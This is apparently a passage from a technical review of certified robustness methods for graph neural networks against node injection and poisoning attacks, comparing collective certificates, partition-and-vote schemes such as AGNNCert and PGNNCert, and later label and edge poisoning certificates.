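Scholten and colleagues' method required knowing the edges of the attacked graph, but they predicted that collective certification would improve it, because an attacker can't be next to every target at once. Lai, Pan and colleagues combined these ideas by treating the unknown connections as variables and searching for the worst ones.

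They use the same random deletion of nodes and edges as node-aware bi-smoothing. Let $E_v$ be the event that at least one message from an injected node reaches target v. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that any such message changes the vote. In a two-layer network, a message can arrive along a direct link or along a path of two steps. If the attack creates $n_1$ direct links and $n_2$ two-step paths to v, then

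$$\Pr(E_v)\ \le\ 1-(1-s)^{n_1}(1-s^2)^{n_2},\qquad s=(1-p_e)(1-p_n).$$

Here $s$ is an upper bound on the chance that a single step survives. The formula treats paths as independent, although several may share a node or an edge. Such paths tend to fail together, so the assumption can only overstate the chance that at least one survives.

As before, each affected copy can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the bound is below half the lead:

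$$1-(1-s)^{n_1}(1-s^2)^{n_2}\ <\ \frac{c_v}{2},\qquad c_v=p_A-p_B.$$

The corrected condition for node-aware bi-smoothing has the same form but uses the chance that an injected edge survives anywhere in the graph. The new condition depends only on messages that can reach the target.

With $p_e=p_n=0.9$, $s$ is 0.01. An injected node that links to a target and two of its neighbours creates one direct link and two longer paths, so the bound is 1.02%. With 68 direct links the bound is 49.5%, so a unanimous vote is still safe, but 69 links raise the bound just above 50%.

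### Certification as budget allocation

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Target v counts as lost if

$$a_1n_1+a_2n_2\ \ge\ \theta_v,\qquad a_i=-\ln(1-s^i),\quad \theta_v=-\ln\!\big(1-\tfrac{c_v}{2}\big).$$

Every path now adds a fixed amount to the target's total, and the target is lost when the total reaches its threshold. In the example, a direct link adds 0.01005, a two-step path adds 0.0001, and a target with a unanimous vote has a threshold of 0.693. Targets with closer votes have lower thresholds, so the attacker can reach those thresholds with fewer edges.

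The attacker has ρτ edges to divide among the targets, which is 840 edges for ρ = 140 injected nodes with τ = 6 edges each. Overturning a unanimous vote through direct links takes 69 edges per target, so the attacker can overturn about 12 such votes, leaving 88 of 100 targets safe. The full calculation gives 86.2% for Cora-ML at these settings, so this simple count accounts for most of the result.

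To make the count exact, let $B$ record the edges between existing and injected nodes, and $C$ the edges among the injected nodes, as in the block matrix at the start. $A$ is the original adjacency matrix. Setting $m_v=1$ marks target v as lost. The worst attack is the solution to

$$\max_{B,\,C,\,m}\ \sum_{v\in\mathbb T}m_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1\sum_w B_{vw}+a_2\sum_w(AB+BC)_{vw}\ \ge\ \theta_v\,m_v,$$

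where w runs over the ρ injected nodes, each injected node has at most τ edges, and every variable is 0 or 1. If the maximum is $M$, at least $|\mathbb T|-M$ targets are safe.

### Edges between injected nodes

A two-step path from an injected node to a target passes through either an existing node or another injected node. $AB$ counts the paths through existing nodes, as when a fake paper cites a neighbour of the target. The defender knows $A$, so this term is linear in the unknown edges. $BC$ counts the paths through other injected nodes. For example, fake paper x reaches target t through fake paper w only if x cites w and w cites t. This path contributes the product $B_{tw}C_{wx}$ to the count, and both factors are unknown, so the constraint is quadratic.

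Attacks such as TDGIA don't use edges between injected nodes, but the definition of B(ρ,τ) allows them, so the proof has to cover them.

The resulting problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. How much an edge helps the attacker depends on which other edges the attacker adds, and there are too many combinations to try. With 140 nodes injected into the 2,110-node Citeseer graph, the attacker has 295,400 possible edges to existing papers and 9,730 among the injected nodes. Lai, Pan and colleagues solved the original problem only for up to 12 injected nodes.

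For larger budgets, the certificate uses a linear relaxation, which lets every yes-or-no variable take any value from 0 to 1 and replaces each product with a new variable. The resulting linear program is much easier to solve. The relaxation keeps every real attack and adds impossible ones with fractional edges, so the attacker's best result can only rise and the certified number can only fall. The guarantee stays valid but may be weaker than necessary.

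How much weaker depends on how the products are replaced. The standard method, Collective-LP1, gives every pair of factors $b$ and $c$ a new variable $q$ with the constraints

$$q\le b,\qquad q\le c,\qquad b+c-q\le 1.$$

If $b$ and $c$ are 0 or 1, these constraints force $q$ to equal their product. If both are 0.025, $q$ can be as large as 0.025, forty times the true product. The attacker in the relaxed problem can therefore spread tiny fractions of an edge over many pairs of nodes and create far more two-step paths than real edges could.

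Collective-LP2 first adds up each injected node's links to other injected nodes. Only this total matters for the path count, so the program needs one product for each injected node and target, instead of one for each pair of injected nodes and each target. For 140 injected nodes and 100 targets, this reduces the new variables from 1.96 million to 14,000. It also limits impossible paths more tightly. On Cora-ML, with $p_e=0.7$, $p_n=0.9$ and ρ = 140, LP2 certified 56.4% of the targets and LP1 certified 17.8%.

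### Results on Cora-ML and Citeseer

Lai, Pan and colleagues set τ to the average degree, rounded up, which is 6 on Cora-ML and 4 on Citeseer. They chose 100 targets at random from the test papers the classifier labelled correctly, and averaged the results over five such selections. They estimated the votes from 100,000 random copies. The table shows the certified ratio in percent, and the collective certificate uses LP2.

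| Graph | $p_e$ | $p_n$ | Certificate | ρ = 20 | ρ = 50 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 120 | ρ = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.9 | 0.9 | Node by node | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | Collective | 97.8 | 94.8 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| Cora-ML | 0.7 | 0.9 | Node by node | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | Collective | 92.6 | 83.6 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| Citeseer | 0.9 | 0.8 | Node by node | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
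| | | | Collective | 97.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| Citeseer | 0.8 | 0.7 | Node by node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | Collective | 89.4 | 75.6 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 36.0 |

The best-known result is 81.2% certified on Citeseer at ρ = 140, where the node-by-node method certified nothing. The abstract gives this budget as 5% of the graph, which is correct for Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers, but too low for Citeseer, where 140 nodes are 6.6%. The certified percentages are shares of the papers that the classifier had already labelled correctly, so they can't be read as certified accuracy.

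LP2 took about a minute at ρ = 140 and less than 90 seconds at ρ = 160, where LP1 took about 1,000 seconds. Lai, Pan and colleagues also certified all the test papers, more than 1,500 of them, at once in under three minutes. Certified accuracy in that test fell only slightly as ρ grew, while the node-by-node method failed at about 50 injected nodes. The collective certificate has a larger advantage with more targets because the attacker has to spread the same budget of edges over all of them.

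### Why the node-by-node certificate drops to zero

On Cora-ML with $p_e=p_n=0.9$, the node-by-node ratio falls from 100% at ρ = 100 to 0% at ρ = 120. The injected nodes don't suddenly become more harmful at that point. The node-by-node method can certify a prediction only if $\tilde p$, its bound on the chance that every injected edge vanishes, exceeds 1/2. At τ = 6,

$$\tilde p=\big(0.9+0.1\times0.99^6\big)^{\rho}=0.99415^{\rho},$$

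which is above 1/2 for 118 nodes and below it for 119. This limit is the same for every target, so all the certificates fail together.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues require a lead of about 80 percentage points at ρ = 100, or 89 points with the correction from the previous section. At ρ = 118, they require a nearly unanimous vote even without the correction. The ratio probably starts to fall before 118, but the table has no budgets between 100 and 120. The same calculation gives limits of 41, 44 and 10 nodes for the other three settings in the table, consistent with the budgets at which their ratios reach zero.

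The collective ratio falls gradually because each injected node adds only a few edges, and the attacker still has to choose where to use them.

### Small budgets and fractional targets

At small budgets, the collective certificate is often weaker than the node-by-node method. With 20 injected nodes and $p_e=p_n=0.9$, it certified 97.8% of the Cora-ML targets, compared with 100% for the node-by-node method.

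Most of this loss comes from the relaxation. Twenty injected nodes can give a target at most 20 direct links, which add up to 0.201, or 29% of the threshold for a unanimous vote. Longer paths add very little. That target is safe in the original problem, but the relaxed problem counts it as 29% lost. With six edges each, the 20 nodes can all link to the same six targets, so the relaxed problem counts 1.74 targets as lost when the true number is zero.

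Lai, Pan and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared LP2 with the original problem. As ρ rose to 12, the certified ratio stayed fairly stable in the original problem but fell by about 5% in the relaxed one.

They suggest using both certificates, which takes little extra work because both rely on the same votes. At any given budget, the defender can use whichever number is larger. For Cora-ML at $p_e=p_n=0.9$, the defender would use the node-by-node result up to about 100 injected nodes and the collective result beyond that.

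### How much the results say about the classifier

The path formula is also loose because it counts one deletable node per step, although a direct link has two nodes and a two-step path has three. In particular, it does not reflect that deleting the target blocks every path at once. In the 81.2% result on Citeseer, $p_n$ is 0.8, so the defender deletes the target in 80% of the copies, and an injected message can reach it in at most 20%. The formula's bound still passes 50% when 35 injected nodes link to the target.

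As with node-aware bi-smoothing, a GCN with fixed weights gives an isolated paper the same label in every copy. These labels make up 80% of the votes, so they decide the result no matter how many nodes are injected. The true certified ratio is therefore 100%, and both 0% and 81.2% underestimate it. An MLP would also have a ratio of 100%.

The same problem affects every GCN setting in the study, because Lai, Pan and colleagues only tried values of $p_n$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Even at 0.5, the defender deletes the target in half of the copies, and other deletions isolate it in some of the rest. The experiments show that the collective proof is much less pessimistic than the older one at large budgets, but they don't show that it can protect a GCN that depends on the graph.

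The method could be more useful with less deletion. With $p_e=0.7$ and $p_n=0.2$, for example, a paper with six links would keep at least one of them in about 65% of the copies, so its citations could affect the result. For a single injected node with six edges, $\tilde p$ is 0.35, and the node-by-node method can't certify anything. The path formula bounds the chance of a message at 44% for any target, so a prediction with a lead of more than 87 points is safe. Few predictions may have such a lead when the copies differ this much, and the experiments did not test these settings.

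The attacker's best strategy would also change. At $p_e=p_n=0.9$, it takes thousands of two-step paths to overcome a unanimous vote, so linking to a hub achieves little. With the milder deletion, 12 such paths are enough. Twelve injected nodes that all link to the same well-cited paper could then overcome the votes of all its neighbours, using 12 edges. The certified ratio would depend heavily on how many papers are next to a hub.

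### Why the guarantee covers only evasion

The proof assumes that an injected node can affect a target only by sending it a message. This is true after training, when the weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, one surviving edge can change the weights and so affect all the targets, including those that no injected message can reach. The attacker no longer has to divide the budget among them, so the collective method loses its advantage.

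Chen, Li and colleagues use bagging to certify many predictions together against poisoning. This works because one poisoned example can affect only a bounded number of the networks that vote. The bound comes from how the defender divides the training data, so it doesn't depend on distances in a graph.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier work as a collective poisoning certificate against node injection. This description combines two different results. Node-aware bi-smoothing covers poisoning but certifies one node at a time, while the collective certificate covers only evasion.

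Lai, Pan and colleagues planned to tighten the relaxation using semidefinite programming, which handles quadratic constraints better than linear programming does. They also planned to cover networks with more than two layers, where a message can pass through several injected nodes and the constraint contains products of three or more unknowns. Neither extension appears to have been published by late 2026.

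Later work has mostly returned to certifying each node separately. *AuditVotes* does so for attacks that add or delete edges. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers injected nodes in the training graph by dividing the graph into parts, training a network on each and taking a vote.

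## AGNNCert and PGNNCert: splitting the graph and voting

A vote over random copies gives a guarantee that holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Two papers from 2025 avoid this uncertainty by using a fixed rule to divide the graph into S subgraphs. Each subgraph produces one vote, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) runs one trained network on every subgraph, and its guarantee covers attacks made after training. PGNNCert, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, trains a separate network on each subgraph, and its guarantee covers attacks made before training.

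The approach comes from image classification. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides a training set into parts with no images in common and trains one network on each. A poisoned image belongs to only one part, so it can change only one network's vote. The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

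A graph is harder to split because any division of the nodes cuts the edges between the parts. For node classification, the 2025 papers therefore keep every node and its features in every subgraph and divide only the edges. PGNNCert also gives every network all the training labels.

### Half of the lead

Suppose label a wins with $n_a$ votes and the runner-up, b, has $n_b$. At worst, an attack that alters one vote moves it from a to b, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the number of altered votes is at most

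$$P=\Big\lfloor \frac{n_a-n_b-\delta}{2}\Big\rfloor,$$

where δ is 0 if a wins a tie with b and 1 if it loses one. The full version of *AGNNCert* proves that this limit also protects a from every other label.

The corrected condition for node-aware bi-smoothing has the same form, but it uses the probability that an injected edge survives instead of the number of altered votes. The guarantee from AGNNCert and PGNNCert is deterministic because the defender counts all S votes rather than estimating them from a sample.

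The number of injected nodes the defender can certify against depends on how many votes each one can alter, which depends on how the defender divides the edges. The table shows the results for S = 50 when *a* wins ties.

| Votes for a and b | Altered votes allowed (P) | Injected nodes, dividing by edge, τ = 5 | Injected nodes, dividing by node, any τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 0 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
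| 45 and 5 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 40 and 10 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 30 and 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 26 and 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In PGNNCert, a vote stays unaltered only if training produces exactly the same weights as before the attack. The defender must therefore fix every random choice in training, including the starting weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, needs special care. An isolated fake node sends no messages, but it could still shift the sequence of random numbers that dropout uses and so change the weights.

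### Dividing by edge

Both papers use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any identifier into a number that looks random. In the edge-based division, the defender hashes the identifiers of an edge's two ends and divides the result by S. The remainder determines which subgraph gets the edge.

An injected node with τ edges can send messages in at most τ subgraphs. In the others it is isolated, so its features can't reach any other node. With ρ injected nodes, the attacker can alter at most ρτ votes, and the prediction is safe if ρτ ≤ P.

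Some of these edges may fall in the same subgraph by chance, but an attacker who knows the hash function can choose neighbours that put each edge in a different subgraph. The proof accounts for this, so at S = 50 a fake node with 26 edges can defeat the certificate by itself.

### Dividing by node

Limiting the damage from such a node requires keeping all its messages in one subgraph. Li and Wang explain why two simple ways of doing this fail. If each node belonged to only one subgraph, every target would get only one vote. If each subgraph kept all the nodes but only the edges that touch its own group, a fake node from another group could still send messages along those edges.

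They solve this by splitting every edge into two directed edges, one for each direction a message can travel. The defender then hashes only the sender to assign each directed edge to a subgraph, so all of a node's outgoing edges go to one subgraph and the node can only receive messages in the others.

The three-paper example from the start shows the difference. Papers t, a and b all cite one another, and a fake paper w now links to all three. Suppose the defender uses three subgraphs, and the hash in the node-based division puts t's outgoing edges in the first, those of a and w in the second, and those of b in the third.

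| Subgraph | Dividing by edge | Dividing by node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t–a, t–w | t→a, t→b, t→w |
| 2 | t–b, a–w | a→t, a→b, a→w, w→t, w→a, w→b |
| 3 | a–b, b–w | b→t, b→a, b→w |

With the edge-based division, w sends messages in all three subgraphs and could overturn a unanimous vote. With the node-based division, it sends messages only in the second, so a 3–0 vote for biology can fall to 2–1 at worst. Giving w more edges would not change this, because they would all start in the same subgraph. At most ρ votes can change, so the condition becomes ρ ≤ P for any degree.

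The proof only works if a node's messages don't depend on how many outgoing edges it has. Li and Wang's GCN meets this condition because they define it as an average over incoming neighbours. If the network also weakened t's messages as t gained outgoing edges, the new edge t→w would alter the first subgraph as well.

PGNNCert formally compares networks with different weights on the same test graph, as if the defender had removed the fake nodes before making predictions. A platform would usually leave them in, but the bound still holds because each fake node sends messages only in the subgraph whose network it may already have altered.

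### Fake nodes with labels

PGNNCert assumes that the injected nodes are not in the labelled training set. The assumption takes up one sentence of the threat model, but the guarantee for node classification depends on it. Let $T$ be the set of labelled nodes and $G_i$ the i-th subgraph. Training chooses the weights of network i to minimise

$$\sum_{v\in T}\ell\big(f_i(G_i)_v,\,y_v\big).$$

Every subgraph contains every node, so this sum covers the same labelled nodes for all S networks. If the attacker adds a labelled node w, each network's loss gains the term $\ell(f_i(G'_i)_w, y_w)$, where $G'_i$ is the subgraph after the attack. This happens even where w has no edges, because the network still classifies w from w's own features. Training would then lead all 50 networks to associate those features with the false label.

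A single labelled fake node can therefore alter all S votes, while the certificate tolerates changes to at most half. One false label among about 900 might do little harm in practice, but the proof allows the fake node to have any features, and extreme feature values can make one example very influential.

PGNNCert's guarantee covers AFGSM, whose injected nodes are unlabelled, but not NIPA, which gives its fake nodes false labels that enter training. A platform could bring an attack like NIPA within the guarantee by never training on labels from unverified accounts.

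The edge-based division would also work if each network left out of training any labelled node that is isolated in its subgraph, as node-aware bi-smoothing does. Each labelled fake node would then be in the training set of at most τ networks. But at S = 50, each network would train on fewer than about 100 Cora-ML labels instead of 900.

In the node-based division, skipping isolated nodes would not be enough, because a fake node still receives messages in other subgraphs. The defender would have to use each label only in the subgraph where its node sends messages. This follows the original image method, which hashes each labelled example into a single part (*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, 2022). Each network would then have about 18 labels for seven classes.

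The same problem affects PGNNCert's claim that it also covers arbitrary changes to the features of existing nodes. Gosch and colleagues object that this claim holds only for classifying whole graphs. In node classification, every node is in all the subgraphs, so a labelled node with altered features is used to train every network.

### Accuracy with and without splitting

The table shows clean accuracy in percent for a GCN and for both methods with a GCN as the base network. Each test used 30% of the nodes for training.

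| Graph | Average degree | GCN | AGNNCert, by edge | AGNNCert, by node | PGNNCert, by edge | PGNNCert, by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5.6 | 73 | 70 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 66 | 65 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 86 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 85 |
| Amazon Computers | 71.5 | 81 | 76 | 76 | 81 | 81 |

Splitting lowers accuracy by at most five points here, but the baseline is weak. Lai, Zhu and colleagues reported 81.6% accuracy on Cora-ML for an ordinary GCN trained with fewer than half as many labels.

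The MLP, which ignores edges, is again the more demanding comparison. Gosch and colleagues ran the node-based version of PGNNCert with 60 subgraphs, using its published code and data splits. Its certified accuracy was lower than an MLP's on every graph they tested. They tested robustness to edge changes rather than injected nodes, but neither edges nor unlabelled injected nodes can affect an MLP.

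The Pubmed result is harder to reconcile with the published figures. PGNNCert's clean accuracy there is 83% to 85%, while the MLP in the main experiments by Gosch and colleagues reached only 73%. They used different splits, so the two figures are not directly comparable. There is no such conflict on Cora-ML and Citeseer, where their MLP reached 74% and 70%.

### How thin the subgraphs are

The results are weak because each subgraph keeps so few edges. Cora-ML has 8,416 edges among 2,995 papers, so the edge-based division at S = 50 leaves about 168 edges in each subgraph. The node-based division leaves about 337 one-way edges in each. On average, a paper receives messages in fewer than six of the 50 subgraphs.

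Splitting the graph disrupts longer paths even more. A message can travel two steps only if both links are in the same subgraph. With random hashing, this is true of about one two-step path in 50, and the rest don't exist in any subgraph.

Gosch and colleagues found that splitting Cora-ML into more than 50 subgraphs leaves almost no connectivity. When they trained GCNs on hashed edges without further help, the vote became less accurate than an MLP at about 30 subgraphs. With 30 votes, the defender can certify against at most 15 injected nodes.

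In AGNNCert, all the votes come from one network. Suppose a paper has six links and the defender uses 300 subgraphs. The paper receives no messages in at least 294 of them, so the network classifies it from its own words and gives the same label each time. That label leads by at least 288 votes, whatever the links contribute. As with bi-smoothing, the links of most papers can't affect the outcome.

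This also explains why AGNNCert's certified accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows. Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy at 200 changes, which requires at least 400 subgraphs. Their stated defaults are 30 subgraphs for node classification and 300 for graph classification, but these are probably swapped, since 30 votes can't certify more than 15 changes.

AGNNCert's certificate is much closer to the true limit than bi-smoothing's because AGNNCert never deletes the target. At S = 50, an attacker with 26 fake nodes in different subgraphs can link each one to the target and, if the features are unrestricted, win the vote. If the attacker can't choose the identifiers, it takes about 36 random accounts on average to cover 26 subgraphs. None of these nodes would affect an MLP's prediction for the target.

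### Certified accuracy against poisoning

PGNNCert's votes can differ even for an isolated paper, because each network has its own weights. On Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs, the node-based version had 67.5% clean accuracy and 58.8% certified accuracy at 25 altered networks. The limit at this setting is 30, so most correct predictions were nearly unanimous. One likely reason is that all the networks train on the same features and labels and have few edges to set them apart.

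The vote is less decisive when the task is to classify whole graphs. On a dataset of protein graphs, certified accuracy with the edge-based division fell from 74.4% with no attack to 51.8% at five changed edges and 26.0% at ten. It was zero at 15, although 60 votes could in principle certify up to 30. In this task each subgraph drops its isolated nodes, so the division removes node features as well as edges.

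The PGNNCert paper also tests the node-based version against Meta-attack, an older poisoning method. After 40 changes to Cora-ML, well beyond the certified budget, accuracy was still 66.1%. Attacks that don't target the vote can therefore do little harm even where the certificate no longer applies. The test does not cover an attacker who knows the hash function and could use it to place changes in as many subgraphs as possible.

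### The comparison at τ = 5

Li and Wang compared AGNNCert and node-aware bi-smoothing on attacks that inject nodes after training, with five edges per injected node. They report that AGNNCert's edge-based version did about as well as bi-smoothing and its node-based version did much better.

The size of the lead depends on the settings. With 300 subgraphs, the node-based division can certify against up to 150 nodes and the edge-based one against up to 30. Bi-smoothing with $p_n=p_e=0.9$ can certify against up to 141 at τ = 5. At τ = 100, its limit falls to ten, while the node-based division's remains 150.

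The PGNNCert paper compares its two versions with the methods that Lai, Zhu and colleagues tested for poisoning at τ = 5. The node-based version had the highest certified accuracy, followed by the exclude variant of bi-smoothing and then the edge-based version. The include variant, bagging and edge deletion all had lower certified accuracy than these three.

With S = 50, the edge-based version certifies nothing beyond five injected nodes, so it can be ahead of the include variant only up to that point. The include variant still certified 35.1% of Cora-ML predictions at ten injected nodes. The edge-based version's loss to the exclude variant is also uncertain, because the published certified figures for the exclude variant appear to be too high. The node-based version came out ahead even against those figures.

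The methods also make different assumptions about the attacker. Bi-smoothing leaves isolated nodes out of training, so its guarantee covers injected nodes with false labels, while PGNNCert's does not. The comparison therefore shows that node-based splitting is better against unlabelled fake nodes, but not which method to use when attackers can add falsely labelled ones.

### The cost of many networks

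PGNNCert trains S networks, so it takes roughly S times as much computation as ordinary training, although the defender can train the networks in parallel. This is still much less computation than certifying bi-smoothing against poisoning, which took 1,000 networks. Gosch and colleagues could not run the published PGNNCert code with more than about 60 subgraphs because of memory limits.

AGNNCert needs only one network, but Li and Wang train it on the subgraphs as well as the full graph, because the votes come from subgraphs. This increased the time for each pass through the training data on Cora-ML from 0.03 seconds to about 18, which is similar to bi-smoothing. Certification was far faster than with bi-smoothing, because AGNNCert needs only one prediction per subgraph, while bi-smoothing used 50,000 random copies. On Pubmed, certification took 43 seconds with the node-based version and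 nearly 17 hours with bi-smoothing.

Li and Wang also tested a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, split into 80 subgraphs. Each training pass took 287 seconds instead of 3.2, and accuracy fell from 72% to 68%. They report that the node-based version tolerated up to 50 changes on this graph. That figure must come from a test with more subgraphs, because a vote among 80 can tolerate at most 40 changes.

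### When only the node budget counts

With the node-based division, the guarantee doesn't depend on τ. A fake account with one connection counts the same as one connected to every other account, so the platform doesn't have to enforce a degree limit. Bagging has the same property, but each of its samples leaves out most of the nodes and their labels. PGNNCert keeps every node and label for every neural network, and each one-way link appears in exactly one subgraph.

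The node budget is then the only measure of the attacker's strength, and it can be cheap to exceed. At S = 50, the certificate covers at most 25 fake accounts. At 8 cents each, the lowest price for a verified account in the Cambridge index, 26 accounts would cost about two dollars. Where accounts are that cheap, a guarantee covering only 25 would be of little use to a large platform, even though it allows each account any number of edges.

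To certify against more nodes, the defender has to use more subgraphs. A budget of ρ needs at least 2ρ votes, but a target with d genuine neighbours receives messages in at most d subgraphs. If the defender protects the target against more fake neighbours than it has genuine ones (ρ > d), more than half of the votes come from subgraphs in which the target has no neighbours.

This affects dense graphs less. At S = 50, an average product in Amazon Computers still has about 1.4 incoming links per subgraph, which may be why PGNNCert lost no accuracy there. On the full Reddit graph, which has an average degree of 99.6, an average post would have about two.

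For sparse graphs, a better voting rule is unlikely to help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that partition-and-vote methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and each network learns as efficiently as possible from its share of the data. Networks that can learn more from a subgraph with few links are needed more than a better voting rule.

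## Certificates against poisoned labels and edges, and whether they cover added nodes

Deep self-training graph partition aggregation (ST-GPA), a 2026 certificate by Gosch and colleagues, adds predicted labels and edges to each network's small share of the graph before training, to help the network learn more from it. It can also divide the training labels among the networks, whereas PGNNCert gives every network all of them. The guarantee covers false labels and changed edges among existing nodes, but not injected nodes. An injected node can influence every network in the vote through the predicted labels and edges.

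### What the attacker may change

Let $E$ be the set of edges, $X$ the features and $y$ the labels, with a blank entry for each unlabelled node. The attacker can turn the graph into any member of

$$\big\{(E',X,y')\;:\;\delta(y',y)\le r_l,\ \ \Delta(E',E)\le r_s\big\}.$$

Here δ counts the nodes whose label entry has changed, and Δ counts added and deleted edges together, so moving an edge counts as two changes. There is no degree budget, so the attacker can attach all $r_s$ new edges to one node. The features $X$ stay the same, and since $X$ has one row per node, the attacker can't add or remove nodes either.

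Each changed label or edge alters at most one of the k votes so, as with PGNNCert, the number of changes must not exceed half the winner's lead. If 150 of 200 networks vote for biology and 50 for physics, and biology wins ties, the prediction is safe against any 50 changes. These could be 30 false labels and 20 new edges, or 25 moved edges, each of which counts as two changes.

### Filling in the missing labels and edges

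ST-GPA assigns each label to a network by hashing the features of its node, and each edge by hashing the features of the two nodes it connects. An attacker who can't change features therefore can't move an existing label or edge from one network to another.

Against false labels, every network gets the whole graph but only its share of the labels. Training then has three steps:

1. The known labels spread along the edges to nearby nodes. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive pseudo-labels, which the network treats as real.
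2. A network trains on all these labels, and its 50 most confident predictions per class become further pseudo-labels.
3. A final network trains on the enlarged set and casts one vote.

To defend against changed edges, the defender gives every network all the labels but only its share of the edges. A first network predicts the class of every node. The defender then adds pseudo-edges between the pairs of nodes that this network most confidently places in the same class, and trains a second network on the resulting graph. To defend against changes to both labels and edges, the defender splits both and adds pseudo-edges before pseudo-labels.

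The proof still holds because each network's pseudo-labels and pseudo-edges come only from its own share of the data and from features that the attacker can't change. One false label may produce dozens of false pseudo-labels, but they all affect the same network. The guarantee is deterministic, and it is a lower bound because a corrupted network may still vote correctly.

The defender also has to choose the number of pseudo-edges in advance. Gosch and colleagues set it as a multiple of the number of edges in the original graph. If the defender counted the edges after the attack instead, a single added edge would change the number of pseudo-edges in every subgraph, and the proof would fail.

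### Certified results

The main tests used GCNs, GATs and APPNP (which spreads its predictions along the edges) on Cora-ML, Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed. When Cora-ML's 843 training labels are split among 80 networks, each network gets about ten labels to cover seven classes. Without pseudo-labels, the vote was about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. Pseudo-labels raised it to around 80%, with a certificate for up to 40 false labels.

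The gain against changed edges is smaller. The vote reached about 76% clean accuracy, and with 800 networks it could certify up to 400 edge changes. But an MLP, which is immune to edge changes, scored between 68% and 74% on the four graphs. The benefit over the MLP is therefore a few percentage points, and it disappears as the budget grows and certified accuracy falls below the MLP's.

Certifying against both attacks at once works only on larger graphs. The small graphs had enough data for only about ten networks, and the method certified almost nothing on them against even one change.

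Pseudo-edges also depend on homophily. In tests on artificial graphs, the method began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when the share exceeded 70%. In Cora, the share is 81%.

### QPCert and LabelCert: certifying a single network

ST-GPA protects a vote among many networks, while two earlier certificates cover a single network trained on the whole graph. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPCert, which covers limited changes to the features of unverified nodes. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters the features of the test node as well as the training data. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced LabelCert, which covers changes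 to some of the training labels. Both certificates assume that the edges and the set of nodes stay fixed.

The two proofs use a result about very wide networks. With infinitely wide layers and a particular loss function, a trained network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that is much easier to analyse. For two classes, with labels +1 and −1, the score of node t is

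$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where m is the number of labelled nodes and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives to labelled node i. $Q_{ti}$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network responds to nodes t and i. It depends on the features and edges but not on the labels. The sign of $p_t$ is the predicted class.

LabelCert looks for the false labels $\tilde y$ that do the most damage to this score:

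$$\min_{\tilde y,\,\alpha}\ s_t\,\big(\alpha_1\tilde y_1 Q_{t1}+\dots+\alpha_m\tilde y_m Q_{tm}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta(\tilde y,y)\le r_l,\ \ \alpha\in\mathcal S(\tilde y).$$

Here $s_t$ is the class predicted before the attack, +1 or −1, and $\mathcal S(\tilde y)$ contains the weights that training on the false labels could produce. The training problem is convex, so the equations and inequalities that describe its optimum can replace it. $Q$ is a known matrix, and every remaining product of unknowns either includes a factor with only two possible values or must equal zero. Linear constraints with binary variables can express such products exactly, which gives a mixed-integer linear program with 3m binary variables. If its minimum is positive, no allowed set of false labels can change the prediction; otherwise, at least one can.

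QPCert has to let $Q$ vary because the features vary. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for every entry of $Q$ and lets the solver use any value between them. These ranges include kernels that no real attack could produce, so QPCert gives a lower bound on robustness rather than an exact answer.

In LabelCert's experiments on Citeseer with 120 training labels, a GCN classified 66% of test papers correctly. Its certified accuracy was 10.7% with one false label allowed and zero with two. Because the certificate is exact, an attacker could change a correct prediction for 55% of the papers by falsifying the right label. A GCN without the non-linear step had a certified accuracy of 35.3% against one false label.

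The attacker may need different false labels to change the prediction for each paper, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also derived an exact collective certificate. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 training labels, four false labels were enough to change any single prediction, but no set of four could change more than about 56% of a GCN's predictions on 50 test papers. A fifth false label did not raise this maximum, and the cause of the plateau is unknown.

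Gosch and colleagues compared ST-GPA with LabelCert on two-class Cora-ML. With 5% of the labels open to attack, certified accuracy was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for LabelCert. With 10%, it was 36.2% for ST-GPA and 32.6% for LabelCert. A lower bound can exceed an exact result because the two certificates apply to different classifiers. The ST-GPA figure at 5% varied by almost 18 points between runs.

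### One injected node with no edges

Gosch and colleagues note that the node injection certificate of Lai, Zhu and colleagues doesn't apply to their threat model. Gosch and colleagues' certificate doesn't apply to the threat model of Lai, Zhu and colleagues either, because of the training steps.

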